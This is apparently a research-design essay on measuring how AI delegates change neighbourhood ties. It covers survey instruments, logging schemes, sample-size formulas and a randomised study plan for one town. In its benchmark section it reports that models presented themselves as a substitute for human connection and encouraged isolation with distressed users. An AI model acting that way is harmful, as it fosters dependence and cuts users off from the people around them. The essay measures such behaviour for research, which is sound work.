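Nobody appears to have followed a whole community while some of its members started using AI delegates. Researchers have well-tested ways to measure ties between people and to estimate what would have happened without the delegates, but few ways to record what a delegate did when it acted between two people.

### Questions about ties and cohesion

| Instrument | Example | What it misses |
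|---|---|---|
| Name generator | With whom have you discussed important matters in the past six months? | Weak ties, such as that with a plumber |
| Aggregated relational data | How many households do you know that have five or more children? | Which ties a person has gained or lost |
| Position generator | Do you know a hairdresser, a cleaner or a lawyer well enough to contact them? | Whether they would help |
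| Collective-efficacy scale | Would your neighbours step in if children were spraying graffiti? | Whether anyone has actually helped |
| Time-use diary | What did you do yesterday, and who was with you? | Brief chats, and contact on other days |
| Trust game | How much of £10 would you pass to a stranger from your town? | Whether people know each other |
| Cross-class friendship rate | What share of poorer people's Facebook friends are better off? | Friendships that have lapsed |
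| Official survey | How often do you feel lonely? | Changes within a small neighbourhood |

A name generator asks people to list the people with whom they have a certain kind of contact. In the best-known version, from the US General Social Survey, the share of Americans who named nobody rose from 8.1% in 1985 to 22.6% in 2004, and newspapers reported that the country had become lonelier. Fischer argued in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (2009) that the rise was almost certainly an artefact. Of those who named nobody in 2004, 80% said they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives outside their home and workplace.

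The 2004 question came near the end of the interview, after a demanding set of questions about organisations. *Contributions of the General Social Survey to Egocentric Network Research* (Marsden, Fekete and Baum, 2019) describes a 2010 experiment that varied the question's position. About 5% of people named nobody when the question came midway through the interview, compared with more than 20% when it came near the end. A study of AI agents could produce the same false decline by adding a long set of questions about AI just before the questions about ties.

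Questions about particular favours, like those that Banerjee and colleagues asked in Karnataka, suit research on AI delegates better than questions about confidants. In the couple's building, researchers could ask who recommended the last plumber and who last fed someone else's cat. Either side can report a tie, so researchers don't need to interview everyone. Banerjee and colleagues interviewed 46% of households in the first round, which gave them at least one household in about 71% of all pairs (1 − 0.54²).

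Aggregated relational data, collected by asking people how many members of particular groups they know, can capture weak ties that few people would think to list. If 2% of a town's residents are nurses, someone who knows six of them probably knows about 300 people there (6 ÷ 0.02). Asking about several such groups makes the estimate more reliable. Marsden and colleagues report that, by this method, the typical American had an estimated 550 acquaintances in 2006 but trusted only 17 people.

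The answers also indicate which groups mix. If people who know many government employees also tend to know many families with relatives abroad, the two groups probably mix. The Hyderabad survey estimated neighbourhood networks this way, using about 55 households in each neighbourhood. However, people tend to undercount their contacts in large groups.

The collective-efficacy scale measures cohesion more directly. Sociologists used it in a 1995 survey of 8,782 people in 343 Chicago neighbourhoods. Residents answered five questions about whether neighbours helped and trusted each other, and five about whether neighbours would intervene, for instance if budget cuts threatened the local fire station. Neighbourhoods with higher scores had less violence, even after adjustment for poverty and earlier violence. But the scale records expectations, and residents might still describe their neighbours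 as helpful years after they stopped asking them for anything. A study of agents should also count the favours people did in the past month.

Theories of delegation disagree about how people use the time they save, and time diaries are the best way to find out. The American Time Use Survey covers only one day per person, so its averages are informative about large groups but not about individuals. Diaries also rarely record brief contact, such as a two-minute chat on the stairs.

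In a trust game, one player receives £10 and can pass any part of it to another. Researchers triple that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Players who exaggerate their trust risk losing real money, which survey respondents don't. But the players are usually strangers, so the game doesn't show how many people they know, and a town's residents could remain trusting while knowing fewer and fewer people.

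Records from online networks cover far more people. In *Social capital I*, Chetty and colleagues (2022) used 21 billion Facebook friendships to measure how many better-off friends poorer Americans have. A companion paper separated the chance that people of different classes meet from the chance that they become friends once they do. Agents seem more likely to affect the chance of meeting, since they remove errands on which people might meet. But people seldom delete old friends from Facebook, so these records could still show friendships long after contact had stopped.

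Official surveys are useful mainly for tracking long-term trends. In England's Community Life Survey, people report how often they feel lonely and whether somebody would be there if they needed help. Few official surveys include enough people from one neighbourhood to detect a change there. When an AI agent has negotiated for somebody, researchers could add the Subjective Value Inventory to learn whether the two sides would deal with each other again.

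### Testing local knowledge without the agent

A test of tacit knowledge should ask people to do something and not to explain how they do it. No standard test exists for the kind of knowledge that delegation might erode, but researchers could try four tasks, with phones put away:

- **Finding help.** Residents name a tradesperson they would trust with a leak that night. Researchers then check whether that person exists, does such work and has satisfied customers nearby.
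- **Predicting people.** Tenants predict how their landlord would respond to three requests, such as a late rent payment. The landlord answers the same questions separately, and the score is the number of matches.
- **Settling a dispute.** Residents act out a conversation about noise with an actor who plays a neighbour. Local mediators rate recordings without knowing who uses an agent.
- **Coping with an outage.** Volunteers go without their agents on a randomly chosen weekday and have to arrange a small repair. Researchers record how long it takes and whom they ask.

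The landlord test comes closest to measuring the couple's sense of when the landlord is about to give way. Some people were never good at this, so researchers should test everyone before agents arrive and again afterwards. In the second round, they should let half of the participants use their agents. If people with agents do better than anyone did before, the town may have lost a skill without losing the ability to get pipes mended. Whether losing the skill matters depends on the contact between people that used to come with it, which these tests don't measure.

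### Why counts of messages and bookings mislead

Message counts are an ambiguous measure of contact between people when AI agents send some of the messages. Two friends can arrange dinner with two texts, but their agents might exchange fourteen messages comparing calendars without either friend writing anything. Counts of bookings are just as ambiguous, because they don't show what each booking replaced.

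Fewer requests between people don't necessarily mean weaker ties. Blind and low-vision people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) used AI for routine tasks that had once required help from friends, relatives or bystanders. They felt like less of a burden and could save their requests for situations that needed a person. A drop in AI use is also hard to interpret, because Wan and Hwang's interviewees tended to use AI less once it had helped them.

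Researchers also cannot rely on people's own accounts of how much they use AI. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial ended, participants who had given up AI for a fortnight reported using it less than the comparison group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But the ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no detectable difference between the groups in time spent or number of messages. The participants may have misremembered, or the smaller sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

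To be useful for studying ties, a log would have to separate the following:

| What to record about each contact | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who started it | The user, the user's agent, the other person or their agent |
| Who approved it | The user read it, the user had given general permission, or nobody did |
| Who received it | A person, another agent or a company's booking system |
| How the two people know each other | Close friends, acquaintances, strangers or not at all |
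| What it replaced | A call, a message, a visit, a web form or nothing |
| What followed | A direct conversation, a meeting or neither |

Software can record who started, approved and received a message, but only the user can say what the message replaced. The agent could ask the user this after a small random sample of tasks. The answers would be guesses, but people can probably remember how they used to do a task such as booking a plumber.

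### What current benchmarks and panels measure

Companies and researchers already monitor some social effects of AI, but most of their benchmarks score a model's replies rather than what happens to its users. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages that came from real conversations or closely imitated them. On one of its nine checks, models failed 63% of the time by presenting themselves as a source of comfort, or as a replacement for human connection, when a user was distressed or had relationship trouble. This isn't the failure rate in ordinary use, because the benchmark applied a check to a message only if at least one of three older models had failed it on that message.

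*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test ten models. The behaviours it counts as harmful to social relationships include taking sides in a conflict and encouraging isolation. The models avoided such behaviour in 53.9% of evaluations on average, but individual models ranged from 17.3% to 83.3%. Another benchmark, *INTIMA* (2025), uses 368 prompts to test whether models encourage or resist people who seek companionship from them.

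Benchmarks like these can identify a bad model before millions of people use it, which no survey can do. But they only test the model's behaviour in conversation, so an agent that politely books a plumber would pass even if the couple then never spoke to the neighbour downstairs again.

Studies that follow people mostly concern companions or general chatbots:

- **Companion trial.** Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no significant overall effect on people's social health and relationships over 21 days.
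- **OpenAI and MIT trial.** In a four-week study of 981 people in 2025, those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have been the cause.
- **Gallup survey.** Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), quoting 404 Media, reports that 93% of more than 16,000 young people had at least one strong in-person friendship and 33% had an AI companion. Repeating the survey could reveal a trend, though not its cause.

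The three-week advice trial measured satisfaction with real social contact, and a panel study of people who delegate tasks to AI could reuse that question. Such a study should also measure reliance on AI separately from harm, because someone can delegate every booking and still see plenty of friends. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined companion chats that 110 people donated for research. It found behaviours linked to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of conversations, but visible harm to people or their relationships in only 10.5%.

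### Designs that reveal effects on bystanders

The simplest experiment is to give agents to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who don't get one. As more people have agents, it becomes easier to pay a random group to stop using them, as Zhao and colleagues did with AI services. They blocked 36 services in participants' browsers and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for use on other devices. Having the comparison group abstain for a day reduces the risk that people report more social contact because they think the researchers expect it.

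Often researchers can only encourage people to start or stop using an agent, for example by offering a free subscription. Suppose 50% of people who receive the offer use an agent, compared with 10% of those who don't, and people who receive it make an average of 0.2 fewer calls to neighbours a month. If the offer affects calls only by changing who uses an agent, the whole difference comes from the 40% of people it persuaded, who make an average of 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 fewer calls a month. That assumption fails if people without an agent also change their behaviour because their neighbours have one.

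A council or housing association could introduce an agent one building at a time, in random order. Comparing whole buildings during this staggered rollout can reveal effects on residents who don't use the agent. The comparison ends when the last building gets the agent, so losses that take five years to appear would be hard to detect.

Two-stage randomisation is better suited to the central question. Researchers first randomly decide what share of each community will receive agents, then randomly choose which people will get them. The invented figures below show why both steps matter.

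| Share of households offered an agent | Favours a month, households with an offer | Favours a month, households without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Within each building, households offered an agent do only 0.1 fewer favours than their neighbours, so a researcher running an ordinary experiment would conclude that agents hardly matter. But households without an offer do 0.5 fewer favours in buildings where 60% of households received one than in buildings with no agents. The researcher would have to compare buildings to see that households without an offer lose almost as much as those with one.

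In a study published in 2013, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used this design to test job-search help for young graduates in France. Across 235 areas, they varied the share of job seekers who received help. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who did not.

### How many people and communities a study needs

A difference of d = 0.1 is small, but about as large as the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

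n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d (80% power). For d = 0.1, n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01 = 1,568.

This formula assumes that people's answers are independent, but neighbours share shops, landlords and each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of variation in the answers that lies between communities and not within them. If researchers interview m people in each community, they have to multiply the sample by the design effect:

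design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 people per community and ρ = 0.05, this is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each group then needs about 5,400 people (1,568 × 3.45) in 109 communities, so a study with two groups needs 218 communities.

Interviewing more people in each community helps little. With 20 interviews per community, each group needs about 3,060 people in 153 communities. Even if researchers interviewed every resident of very large communities, they would still need 79 communities per group, because 1,568 × 0.05 is 78.4. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about a small effect by comparing two towns, one with agents and one without, however many people they interview.

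The right value of ρ depends on the question. In the Chicago survey, 21% of the variation in collective efficacy lay between neighbourhoods, which gives a ρ of 0.21. At that value, the design effect is 11.3 and each group needs about 355 communities. Surveying the same people beforehand can greatly reduce the number of communities needed, because researchers can then subtract existing differences.

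Low uptake makes effects harder to detect. If only half of the people offered an agent use it, an effect of 0.1 on users shrinks to 0.05 when averaged across everyone offered one, and the study needs four times as many people to detect it. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the effect they found on loneliness. Repeated surveys made their estimate more precise than the plan implied, but it is still consistent with anything from almost no effect to nearly twice the one reported.

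### Threats to the results

**Existing trends.** According to time-use diaries, Americans' average time with friends fell from about an hour a day in 2003 to roughly half that in 2019, then fell further in the pandemic, all before ChatGPT existed. Studies cited by Marsden and colleagues found that over earlier decades Americans had been socialising less with neighbours, but about as much as before, or slightly more, with friends and relatives. Researchers who compared 2020 with 2026 could mistake a recovery from lockdown for an effect of AI, while those who started in 2003 could blame AI for a decline that began long before ChatGPT. A comparison group solves this problem only if the same trends affect both groups equally.

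Self-selection can bias comparisons between people who use agents and people who don't, because those who buy agents may be busier, richer or less fond of phone calls. Volunteers for experiments also differ from other people. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most. Even randomly assigned groups can become less alike when people drop out. In that trial, 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

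An AI agent could change substantially during a three-year study. xAI, for example, cut its models' failure rate on EUDAIMONIA from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months. Researchers could freeze one version, but participants would soon be using an outdated product. It seems better to let everyone use current versions, record which version each person used, and enrol new participants each year so that early and late versions can be compared.

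**Slow effects.** In Zhao and colleagues' two-week study, the gap in daily social contact grew over time, and loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. But two weeks is too short to reveal losses that take years to appear. A short trial could also overstate the harm if people take a few months to find new uses for the time they save.

**Privacy.** An agent's log contains messages from people, such as friends and plumbers, who never agreed to take part in a study. Nguyen and colleagues' chats came from a survey in which only 167 of 303 companion users agreed to donate their conversations, and those who refused may have had the most sensitive ones. The researchers analysed the chats with models on their own machines instead of sending them to an AI company. A study of delegates could protect privacy further by sorting contacts on the user's phone and sending researchers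 only totals, such as "three acquaintances, one direct conversation".

### A study plan for one town

Suppose a town of about 75,000 people has 240 blocks, each a large building or a few neighbouring streets with about 130 households. A three-year study there could work as follows:

1. **Measure the starting point twice.** Researchers survey residents six months apart before offering any agents, so that they know which ties were already declining.
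2. **Vary the share of offers.** They randomly assign 80 blocks to receive no offers, 80 to have offers for 20% of households and 80 to have offers for 60%. They then choose the households at random.
3. **Offer agents.** Chosen households get a free AI agent and help with setting it up. If half of them use it regularly and 10% of other households buy one, the shares of users will be about 10%, 18% and 34%. The middle figure is close to the share of households that took loans in the Karnataka villages where ties declined.
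4. **Interview bystanders as well as users.** In every block, researchers follow 30 adults from households without an offer. In the 160 blocks with offers, they also follow 15 adults from households that received one. This makes 9,600 people, whom they survey again after six months and after one, two and three years.
5. **Choose one main outcome in advance.** This could be the number of people outside the household with whom someone exchanged practical help in the past month. Other questions cover confidants, acquaintances, loneliness and collective efficacy, and a smaller group keeps diaries.
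6. **Test local knowledge.** Each year, a random 1,000 participants name a tradesperson and predict a landlord's or neighbour's response. In the third year, volunteers spend a day without their agents.
7. **Track places as well as people.** Researchers record which shops, clubs and cafés open or close, and do the same in several similar towns without the programme.

The main comparison is between people without an offer in the 60% blocks and people in the blocks with no offers. Each group has 2,400 people. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 2.45 and the study could detect a difference of about 0.13. Losing a fifth of the participants would barely change this, because the number of blocks would stay the same. If answers from the first surveys explain half of the later variation, the detectable difference falls to about 0.09.

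The best test of the two theories would combine this outcome with the diaries, which show whether planned contact makes up for lost favours. Both theories could be partly right. If users saw more of their friends while bystanders got less help, the two changes could cancel out in an average across the town.

A study within one town has limits that a larger sample can't remove. Residents have friends in other blocks, so some effects will reach the blocks without offers and make the differences between blocks look smaller. Researchers can partly correct for this by recording how many agents are in use nearby. If the hardware shop closes, everyone loses it, and a comparison between blocks won't detect the loss. The other towns give some indication of such effects, but there are too few towns for a precise estimate.

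The plan is also expensive. If an agent costs £20 a month, subscriptions for the roughly 4,160 households expected to use the offer would cost about £3 million over three years, not counting interviews. An AI company could donate them, as long as it had no control over the data or publication. A housing association with a few dozen buildings could first test the questions and the on-phone logs at much lower cost, but it would have too few buildings to detect small or moderate effects.
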